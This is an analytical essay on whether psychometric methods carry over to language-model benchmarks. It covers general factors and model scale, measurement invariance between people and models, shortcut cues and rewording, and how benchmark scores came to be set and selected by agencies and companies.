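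If every quantity on the right has variance 1 and the unique parts are unrelated to scale and to each other, the skills correlate at √0.7 × √0.7 = 0.7. Among models of the same scale, they don't correlate. With ten such skills, a factor analysis would find one factor accounting for 70% of the total variance. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% in their ten benchmarks and call this strong evidence for a "general capability" factor. It is strong evidence for a common factor, but ten skills that share only scale would give almost the same figure.

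Model size explains part of the general factor. In Burnell's study, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size could account for about half of its variance. Ilić and Gignac's figure was 25%.

Kearns therefore built a statistical model that treats scale separately. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and covered 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced the dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was best understood as a proxy for scale. In the alternative, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, each ability has two parts:

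ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The weight w can differ between abilities, so one may depend heavily on size and another hardly at all. Each test score then depends on the abilities, through loadings, and on an error specific to that test. Kearns also transformed the scores, because performance on a multiple-choice test tends to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing, such as 25% with four options, rises, and flattens out near 100%.

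With both changes, Kearns found three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks that need some feeling for meaning, such as spotting sarcasm, and the third in tasks that require keeping track of several steps. These three factors are more informative than one big factor, and Kearns concludes from them that the general factor was an illusion.

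Another result in the thesis casts doubt on this explanation. When Kearns transformed the scores but left out size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and treating size separately seems to have contributed little. Kearns's model also allows the factors to correlate, and all three grow with size, so a general factor could still appear in the correlations among them, as *g* does among the broad abilities in CHC theory.

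Modelling size separately improved two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra complexity, but slightly worsened several measures of fit alone. Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict a new subtask. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the remaining subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The advantage over the rival method is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask.

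In a simpler and perhaps more revealing calculation in the same thesis, Kearns took each model's score on each subtask, subtracted the score predicted from the model's size, and correlated the remainders. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained.

This might reflect a real general ability, but the number of parameters is only one part of scale. A small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. In the example of the two unrelated skills, if the number of parameters correlates at 0.7 with the true scale of training, controlling for it lowers the correlation between the skills only from 0.7 to about 0.54, even though they share nothing but scale. Kearns's remaining correlation of 0.48 could therefore occur with or without a general ability.

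### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer controlled for progress over time instead of model size. When he removed the linear trend by release date from each of five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. He also argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened as developers began to release models specialised in reasoning.

The most striking evidence for this comes from four benchmarks, on which the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When he instead added models cumulatively in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout.

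Falling correlations wouldn't necessarily mean that abilities had become less related, either. Leading models were approaching the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, and scores that hardly differ, like the lengths of Borsboom's identical rods, show little correlation.

Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and correlates the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the subtraction alone would produce an average very close to this, whatever the benchmarks measure. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. Five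 quantities that always add up to zero and have equal variances have an average correlation of −1/4.

The remainders for MATH, a set of competition problems, still correlated at 0.59 with those for the science questions in GPQA. The remainders for GSM8K's school problems correlated at 0.53 with those for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as routine execution. He may be right, but the benchmarks in the first pair are also harder, and difficulty alone might explain the grouping.

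### Too few models, and too many relatives

If popular benchmarks overlap so much, researchers could try to build narrower ones. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with people. Test-takers complete patterns in Raven's matrices, search boxes for hidden objects without looking in the same place twice, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so the new tests ranked the models mostly as the old ones did.

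The picture version of Raven's matrices looked more distinctive, correlating at only 0.09 with the standard average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. A separate ability for visual patterns would produce these results, but the 0.87 comes from six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Even if the 0.09 came from all ten models, its interval would run from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation with the standard benchmarks could be quite high.

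A larger sample helps less than one might expect, because many language models are closely related. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Kearns kept 4,395, although the whole leaderboard contained only 64 distinct architectures. Suppose a sample has 100 models in ten families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average, these models provide only as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 12, independent ones. Treating them as 100 independent models makes the margin of error far too narrow.

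Similarity among models from the same developer can also look like a link between abilities. If a developer's training text happens to cover both law and chemistry well, all of its models will tend to do well in both. Each new version then adds to the apparent evidence that ability in law is linked to ability in chemistry.

Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families, rather than single models, when they estimated the uncertainty of their correlations. They also repeated the main analyses separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of the nine results held in both groups, including the failure to separate capability labels, so old and weak models alone can't explain that failure. The exception was OR-Bench's stronger correlation with benchmarks that share its label, which had the same direction in both groups but was no longer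 statistically clear.

Testing more models of the same kind may not help much to separate reasoning from knowledge if developers keep improving both together. Kearns suggests experiments that alter the parts of a model linked to a particular ability. A simpler experiment would train one of two copies of a model on many new facts. If its scores then rose on knowledge benchmarks but did not change on reasoning benchmarks, that would be better evidence that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things than scores from another thousand models.

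## Does a correct answer show the same ability in a model as in a person?

Correlations among models can show whether two benchmarks separate the models in different ways, but words like "reasoning" and "knowledge" come from research on people. If a language model and a law student both get 70% on a logic test, their scores show that they reason equally well only if the test works the same way for both.

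This is measurement invariance, with people and models as the two groups instead of pupils from different countries. In symbols:

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

X is a score, θ is the ability, and the right side does not include the group. So if a tester knows how well a test-taker reasons, learning that it is a model rather than a person shouldn't change her prediction of the score. When a single item violates this condition, testers call it differential item functioning.

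### How equal totals can mislead

Suppose a science test has 80 written questions and 20 that require reading a diagram. A group of people and a group of models take it, with these average results (invented here):

| | Written questions (80) | Diagram questions (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 |
| Models | 64 (80%) | 6 (30%) | 70 |

People have a 70% chance of answering a diagram question correctly, while models with the same total score have only a 30% chance. If the total measured a single ability, the question would be equally hard for both groups. A teacher who knows that a pupil scored 70 has a fair idea of how he will do on the next diagram question, but the same guess about a model would be badly wrong.

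The comparison also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 50 questions of each kind, people would still score 70 but models would score 55, with no change in the ability of either. The test's author chose the 80/20 split with pupils in mind, and their scores don't depend on it.

Testers can't tell from the scores alone whether the diagram questions are biased against models or the written questions are biased in their favor. If the written questions are the yardstick, the diagram questions are about 2.2 units harder for models than for people on the log-odds scale of the Rasch model; if the diagram questions are the yardstick, the written ones are easier for models by the same amount. Testers therefore have to choose some items, called anchors, that they trust to be fair. They could also estimate two abilities, one for written science and one for diagrams. Invariance might then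 hold for each, and the result would be an ordinary finding that models read diagrams poorly. Whether this counts as a flaw in the test depends on whether reading diagrams belongs to the construct.

Exams for people also leave out what nearly everyone knows, because a question that every candidate answers correctly doesn't help to tell candidates apart. Davis (2018), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, gives the example that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag. He found that only eight of the 75 questions in a sample physics test for US college applicants drew on knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in minor ways. An examiner can assume that a pupil who passes has this everyday knowledge, but can't assume the same of a program.

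Current models probably get most of Davis's own examples right, but his argument about how examiners choose questions doesn't depend on them. Examiners choose tasks on which people differ, and these aren't necessarily the tasks on which models fail.

### Evidence from exam items and questionnaires

Item-by-item comparisons of people and models seem to be rare for ability tests. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to save money on pilot testing by having language models, instead of pupils, answer new exam questions to estimate their difficulty. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), the models' answers can rank questions by difficulty in much the same order as pupils' answers do, but how closely the orders match varies widely between subjects and tests. In one example, the difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.90 on a scale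 where the items ranged only from −2 to 2. Ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national test with 1,031 items.

Invariance fails when the order or spacing of item difficulties changes, but not when the error is the same for every item. In the Rasch model, a test-taker who finds every item 1.9 units easier than pupils do is 1.9 units more able. The finding that order is preserved unevenly is therefore more informative.

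*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports differential item functioning between languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, an average of 48.3% of the items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, after a correction based on anchor items. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the figure was 31.8%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that started with an even chance. Poor translations may explain part of this. But if translation can change the difficulty of arithmetic problems this much, it would be rash to assume that items keep their relative difficulty when the test-taker is a model instead of a person.

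Psychologists' questionnaires provide more evidence, although their items have no correct answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which three language models took the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire on five personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't fall into the five groups that people's answers form. A common index of internal consistency could still look acceptable. A test can therefore seem reliable in models without measuring what it measures in people.

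Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. One component explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores and covered topics as different as empathy and mindfulness. It partly reflected how readily a model claims to have experiences, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in how willing they are to talk about feelings.

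Models also differ from each other. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models play individual people, based on demographic details, and answer a 44-item personality questionnaire. For each pair of models it compared, between 16 and 22 of the items differed in how strongly they were related to the traits.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism and racism with the bias in reference letters and housing advice that the models wrote. The scores did not match that bias and sometimes indicated the opposite.

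### The case against human tests

Results like these have led some researchers to reject human tests for AI altogether. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) calls it an ontological error to treat AI scores on such tests as strong evidence of human-like traits. The paper compares this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

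A correct answer may not show the same ability in a model as in a person, for two reasons. First, test developers use a sample from some population, such as English-speaking adults, to estimate how strongly each item reflects a trait, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. Second, the trait summarises the behaviour of people, who have human bodies and social lives, and models may differ from one another in quite different ways. Researchers could address the first problem by repeating the estimates with models, but the second may require new constructs.

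In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues analyze one questionnaire item, which asks people how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60² = 36% of the variance in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire 100 times to a June 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

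The gap is probably too large to be due to chance. If the 0.25 were an ordinary correlation from 100 cases, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.43. But 100 runs of one model are hard to compare with 470 people. If Ann filled in the questionnaire 100 times, her answers would vary with her mood and attention, and this variation might be very different from the differences between Ann and Ben. The questionnaire could still measure those differences well. So a low loading across reruns doesn't show that the item would fail to distinguish one model from another. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating one model as a population is disputable, and add that invariance also failed when they had a model play different personas. The example is useful for illustrating the method, but it provides little evidence about ability tests or current models.

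A model's average scores on a personality questionnaire can be similar to people's, but this proves little about its personality. Suppose a model answers "agree a little" to every statement, which scores 4 out of 5. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, and on those the same answer scores 2. With equal numbers of each kind, the average is 3, which is close to the averages of real people. A model whose answers don't depend on the statements can therefore seem to have a normal human personality.

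Their argument also applies to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law raises the average over all questions far more than extra training in chemistry. Nobody has shown that law is a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry. Two models can get the same total because one is good at law and the other at nearly everything else, much like the people and models in the science test.

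Sühr and colleagues make a good case that what a score means for a person doesn't automatically transfer to a language model, but they don't show that it never does. They say that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, and that researchers can only test whether the human measurement model fits language models' answers. If it fit for at least some abilities, interpreting those scores as we do for people would no longer be an error.

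They also list open problems with their alternative. Calibrating an AI-specific test requires a population of models, but thousands of models descend from a few originals, and new models keep replacing old ones. It is also unclear whether a single model should count as an individual or as a population.

### Comparing AI with people anyway

One reason to keep using human tests is that people already have some idea of what a person's score means. Freiesleben would start from a theory of human cognition for the same reason, although he accepts that applying such a theory to language models is a large assumption.

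In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use people mainly as a reference point. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full breadth of human abilities.) They propose testing AI systems on ten faculties, including attention, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tasks, instructions, answer formats and tools to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

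They say explicitly that their taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how. If "outperforms 80% of adults" means only that the system did better than 80% of adults on these tasks, the claim doesn't require the tasks to measure the same ability in the system and in people. They would also include tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, which would help address the gap Davis noticed in exams.

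Burnell and colleagues also expect a system with a serious weakness in one of the framework's ten faculties to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This prediction assumes that test performance is related to real-world performance in AI systems roughly as it is in people. They concede that some human faculties may not be relevant to artificial systems, and that these systems may have processes that people lack.

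Evaluators can also make claims only about tasks, without assuming that models and people share an ability. A travel company that wants to know how often a model translates Spanish booking emails correctly can check a sample and compare the model's error rate with that of its staff. The company does not need to know whether the model understands Spanish as the staff do, as long as later emails resemble the sample.

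This reply is sound, but it gives up much of what makes human exams useful. A person who passes a professional exam can probably also do many things that it doesn't test. A newly qualified lawyer presumably knows not to invent court cases, even if the exam didn't cover this. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. A model's exam result supports the claim that the model answers such questions well, but the employer has to test the rest separately.

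### Scoring AI on a map of human abilities

A single score for general intelligence is perhaps the boldest transfer so far from testing people to testing AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities from the CHC theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%. On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both models are now old, but the method is still of interest.

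Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. They consider CHC theory the most empirically validated account of it, since it summarises over a century of research on test scores. They also argue that testing narrow abilities separately can reveal weaknesses that broader tests hide. For example, a model that can't store new memories may make up for it by keeping a huge amount of text in its input. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.

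They also define tasks rather than fixed datasets. Succeeding on their sample questions isn't enough to pass, and evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two evaluators may give the same model different scores.

An outside assessment, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits the definition with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at only some of them. It also distinguishes the origin of CHC theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests for AI and weight them. The century of research behind the theory supports it as an account of human abilities but doesn't cover those decisions.

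GPT-5's total depends a good deal on the weights. The model scored zero on storing long-term memories. If that ability counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally, its total would fall from 57% to about 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile. Their list of limitations also covers language and culture, but not measurement invariance.

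Speed shows why invariance matters. Psychologists time people on simple tasks because a quick response is evidence of how they process information. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that for most AI systems the delay depends largely on hardware, the number of requests a server handles together, and the network. The same model could become faster because its developer bought better chips. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because of this dependence and suggest measuring it separately.

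Tests of working memory may have a similar problem. A person asked to repeat a series of digits has to remember them once they are gone, but a model usually still has them in its input, so its task may be closer to copying from a note.

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing memories. People who do well on one of these abilities tend to do well on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the uneven profile as a sign of how much is still missing. It could also mean that a classification of human abilities fits models poorly. One model's profile can't settle this, but a researcher could test the same abilities in many models and see whether they are related as CHC theory predicts.

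### Right answers by the wrong route

Another way to compare models with people is to study the response process, the steps a test-taker takes to reach an answer. The classic warning against judging by answers alone is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' unintended body language.

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for similar cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the correct option from surface features of the question, such as the words and word pairs it contained. These classifiers can't reason about causes or follow a legal argument, but they did much better than chance on some of the benchmarks. On others they did no better than chance.

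This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that language models use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore collected results from 44 models, though not for every model on every benchmark, and compared the models' scores on questions the classifiers got right with their scores on questions the classifiers got wrong. Where the classifiers worked well, some models did better on the questions the classifiers got right. The pattern had many exceptions, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The pattern may also arise because some questions are easier for any method.

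Older research went further by changing the cue. In 2019, Niven and Kao found that the word "not" helped predict the answers in a benchmark about arguments, and that BERT, an early language model, exploited this. When they altered such cues in the questions, models performed poorly. This kind of experiment is much better evidence about the response process, because it changes the suspected cause. But it covers only the cues that somebody has thought of, and a result for BERT doesn't show what current models do.

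### The same question in other words

If a person knows how to solve a problem, rewording it usually won't make it much harder. Suppose 100 questions each have ten equally good wordings. A student can solve 70 of the questions in any wording and none of the others. A model can solve every question, but only in seven of its ten wordings. A benchmark that uses one wording per question would give both a score of about 70%. Asking every question in all ten wordings would reveal the difference.

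Jo and Wilson build this difference into a formula. Classical test theory treats an observed result as a true score plus random error. For AI they add a term for the wording:

observed result = capability on the item + effect of the wording + random error

They would add similar terms for the model's settings and for the text that precedes the question. Theories of human testing assume that errors are random and average out, an assumption Jo and Wilson find somewhat reasonable for people. In models, a question's wording can shift results systematically. One team usually writes all the questions in a benchmark and words each in only one way, so these shifts may not cancel out.

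Using more wordings of a question helps only if their effects average out to zero. Researchers have to assume this about the wordings they happen to use, because nobody knows the full range of ways in which people would naturally ask the question.

Jo and Wilson applied several theories of capability to seven open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, using reworded versions of eight tasks. The models are older than today's leading ones, so the results mostly illustrate the method. Average accuracy and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order. Estimates of particular skills depended more on the theory. In one version, poor social reasoning was the only possible explanation for bad film recommendations. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge as another possible explanation, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, although the models' answers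 were the same.

So the answers alone didn't determine which skill was missing. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, and which kinds of variation they have averaged out. They also want evaluators to check whether another plausible theory leads to the same conclusion. Developers who only want quick feedback may find this excessive, but Jo and Wilson reply that a plain average also rests on a theory, even if nobody has written it down.

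People aren't perfectly consistent either. When Jung and colleagues tested reworded questionnaire items on models, they also collected answers from 150 people for comparison. The models were acceptably consistent when the wording changed slightly, but much less so when the answer options appeared in reverse order, which earlier research suggests makes little difference to people. An irrelevant feature such as the order of the options can therefore break invariance.

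If a model's score drops after a rewording that doesn't make the questions harder, something other than the intended ability affected its answers. The new wording should be tried on people too, to check that it isn't harder. If the score doesn't drop, the model probably hadn't just memorised the original text, but it may still use a method that works only for this type of question. Rewording can't show what that method is.

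### Written reasoning and internal mechanisms

Psychologists can ask people to think aloud. Many language models similarly write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader can check this text for mistakes. In the problem about Mia's two pens and ruler, a model might write "2 + 2 + 3 = 7". The answer is right, but the written method only adds up the numbers in the question, so the grader has good reason not to count the answer as evidence of reasoning.

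A correct written solution is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps a model writes may not describe the computation that led to its answer. A researcher could test this by changing one of the steps and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model probably used that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it in some other way, or noticed the error and corrected it.

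Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, also warn that written reasoning may not match what happens inside a model. They had a language model judge other models' responses on nine "cognitive" dimensions, such as memory integration, with six questions about each. An early version marked responses down for not using tools even when no tools were available. After several revisions, the judge's six answers within each dimension agreed fairly well. But all six came from one judge reading the same text, so their agreement shows only that the judge is consistent. The dimensions may or may not describe processes in the model that wrote the response.

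Interpretability researchers try to find the components inside a model that produce a behaviour, then alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. This is close to the ideal evidence for Borsboom's causal account, but Freiesleben notes that the results so far mostly concern narrow tasks such as addition.

Most people add 48 and 37 by adding 8 and 7, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Suppose researchers find that one component of a model estimates that the total is in the eighties while another works out that it ends in 5. If they disable the second component and the model starts to give answers like 83 or 86, they have good evidence that the second component contributes to the result.

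Finding that the model and the person use different methods wouldn't show that the test violates invariance. Two people can also add in different ways and make mistakes on the same sums. The difference matters if the methods fail on different problems. For example, the model's estimate might become too rough with 12-digit numbers, while a patient person can keep carrying. Knowing the model's method would then help researchers predict an error that a test with two-digit numbers could not reveal.

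Researchers who found the mechanism a model uses for addition would learn much less about its ability to solve school word problems than about its ability to add, because word problems also require the model to work out what to add. For an ability as broad as reasoning, researchers would need to find mechanisms that operate across many kinds of task, and Freiesleben doesn't think they have.

A system may also send 48 + 37 to a calculator, in which case the mechanism for addition is outside the model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are hard to separate and people use them together. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

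## Who decides what counts as a benchmark score?

Somebody has to decide whether a model may use a calculator, and the decision can change its score even though the model stays the same. Before a score appears in a product announcement, people also choose the items, write the grading rules, set up the harness and select which results to publish. Over about sixty years, much of the power to make these decisions has moved from individual researchers to government agencies and then to companies.

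### From punch cards to press releases

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) starts its history of benchmarks with handwriting. Around 1960, several American laboratories had methods for recognising handwritten letters and digits, but only the inventors of each method had tested it. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and Highleyman offered to post a copy to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete" and temporary standard, and wrote that a formal one ought to be better thought out. Other laboratories used it anyway, because it was available and they had no other data in common.

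Even this makeshift benchmark was useful. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated the method on their own data, it recognised 19.6%. Bledsoe later used the same data to train his method on 40 of the writers and test it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented case of researchers separating training data from test data.

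The US government became involved because it had stopped trusting AI researchers. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, accused people working on speech recognition of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and in the 1970s funding for AI collapsed. When the defence agency DARPA resumed funding in 1986, its project manager Charles Wayne introduced what became known as the Common Task Framework. Every project had a detailed definition of its task and a numerical measure of success, and NIST, as a neutral party, prepared the test data and ran the evaluations. Researchers disliked this at first, and one compared it to "being in first grade again". But they were soon testing their systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some laboratories joined without any money from DARPA. The linguist Mark Liberman later described these cycles of training and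 testing as an addictive kind of gambling game.

In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) compares benchmarking with the US Army Corps of Engineers' use of cost-benefit analysis, as described by the historian Theodore Porter. The engineers adopted the method when politicians and other agencies stopped accepting their expert judgement. Similarly, an official at DARPA might not understand how a speech recogniser works but can see whether its error rate has fallen since last year. Benchmarks therefore gained authority partly because they settled arguments between people who distrusted each other. This doesn't show that the scores measured an ability, although scores that were easy to fake would probably not have settled the arguments for long.

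In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, took over the role of the government agency. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released 100 million ratings, kept a private test set so that nobody could tailor a model to it, and showed the results on a public leaderboard. About 40,000 teams formed. In 2009 a team won with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then Netflix was also streaming films, so it could see what customers watched and had less need to predict their star ratings, even if the leaderboard accurately showed who could do that best.

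ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that maintains benchmarks, still runs its ARC-AGI-3 test partly as a prize competition on the data-science site Kaggle, but the most visible scores now come from companies announcing their own models. When Google released Gemini in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result so far on 30 of them. Researchers, too, largely justify a new algorithm by beating the previous record, a practice that Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call the "iron rule" of machine learning.

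### What companies choose to show

A company that announces a model also decides which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identifies 231 different benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each highlighted by just one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one release.

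The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include it about 22% of the time (0.468²). The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of the announcements, so by the same calculation two of them would both include it about 6% of the time. A reader who wants to compare two new models will often find few benchmarks reported for both.

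Developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". According to Baack and colleagues, GPQA Diamond's creators wanted difficult questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers mostly use it to advertise how much their models know. This use may be legitimate, but it needs its own evidence because the benchmark was created for a different purpose.

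Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them on its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created.

Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks now serve less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices", which companies use to tell a story of progress. Their evidence for this is good on selection and labelling. A developer whose model is exactly as good as a rival's could run 30 benchmarks, come out ahead on about half of them by luck, and publish only those. The announcement would give the false impression that the developer's model was better, even though every figure in it was correct.

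The fragmentation is probably less serious than the 63.2% suggests. The dataset covers systems that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and developers wouldn't be expected to test a video generator on mathematics. The dataset also leaves out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, where a company may report more results. The finding that companies select benchmarks strategically doesn't show that any particular score is inaccurate.

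Baack and colleagues also claim that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions came after that estimate. But the benchmark was new that year and needed time to spread, so many of those mentions would probably have come in the second half of the year anyway. The criticism didn't stop developers from using the benchmark, but it's hard to tell whether it discouraged some of them.

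### Who sets the terms?

Even an honest developer has to choose what to test. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Making Intelligence* that such choices always involve ethical values, because intelligence is a thick concept, which in philosophy means one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is also a thick concept, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about his body and implies that his condition is good. Calling a system intelligent likewise describes what it can do and praises it, so whoever decides which tasks show intelligence also decides which abilities deserve praise.

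Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find these values in the choice of tasks and in the choice of evidence for validity. SuperGLUE averages eight language tasks into one number, whereas HELM includes the detection of toxic language and states social importance as a reason for its choice of tasks. A team validating a benchmark against success outside the laboratory must decide whose success matters, such as that of American users or of people who speak a language with little text online. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't think a more technical approach would remove these choices. A researcher who defines intelligence as whatever statistical factor a set of tests shares still has to choose the tests.

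They also worry that benchmarks, like school tests, can be self-fulfilling. Benchmarks that suit neural networks attract money and researchers to neural networks, which then improve further. Nobody knows how well other methods, such as Bayesian models, would do with the same resources. A neural network's higher score can accurately show that it recognises more photographs than a Bayesian model, but it doesn't show that neural networks are better in principle.

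Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, make a more political argument. The philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished five forms of oppression, and they find four of them in benchmarking:

- Exploitation: many researchers work to improve public scores, but mostly rich companies can turn the improvements into products.
- Marginalisation: people who work on less widely used languages, or who can't afford the computing power, get little recognition for research that popular leaderboards don't reward.
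- Powerlessness: skilled researchers compete under rules that they can't change, while the public has to take the results on trust.
- Cultural imperialism: one group's idea of, say, a toxic comment becomes the neutral standard for everybody.

Branford and Kraft call the result an avoidable structural injustice, meaning that ordinary, mostly well-meant actions produce it, but powerful companies could change it and don't. They don't accuse most researchers of bad intentions.

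Branford and Kraft acknowledge that many people will find "oppression" too strong a word. Their argument is mainly conceptual and leaves some causal questions open. Developers might neglect a language because no popular benchmark includes it, but also because it has few paying customers or little text to train on, in which case a new benchmark would change less than Branford and Kraft hope. One part of their criticism, though, matches ordinary psychometrics. If developers advertise a benchmark as a test of factual knowledge but most of its questions concern Western countries, it underrepresents the construct, regardless of one's political views.

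### Why outsiders need shared tests

Researchers can also use benchmarks to challenge powerful institutions. Without Highleyman's punch cards, Bledsoe and Browning's 78.4% would have been hard to dispute, because only they had tested their method. A university researcher today can't see inside a company's model, but if the items and the grading program are public and the company sells access, she can run the test herself and publish a lower figure if she gets one. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards, but they object to a small group setting them.

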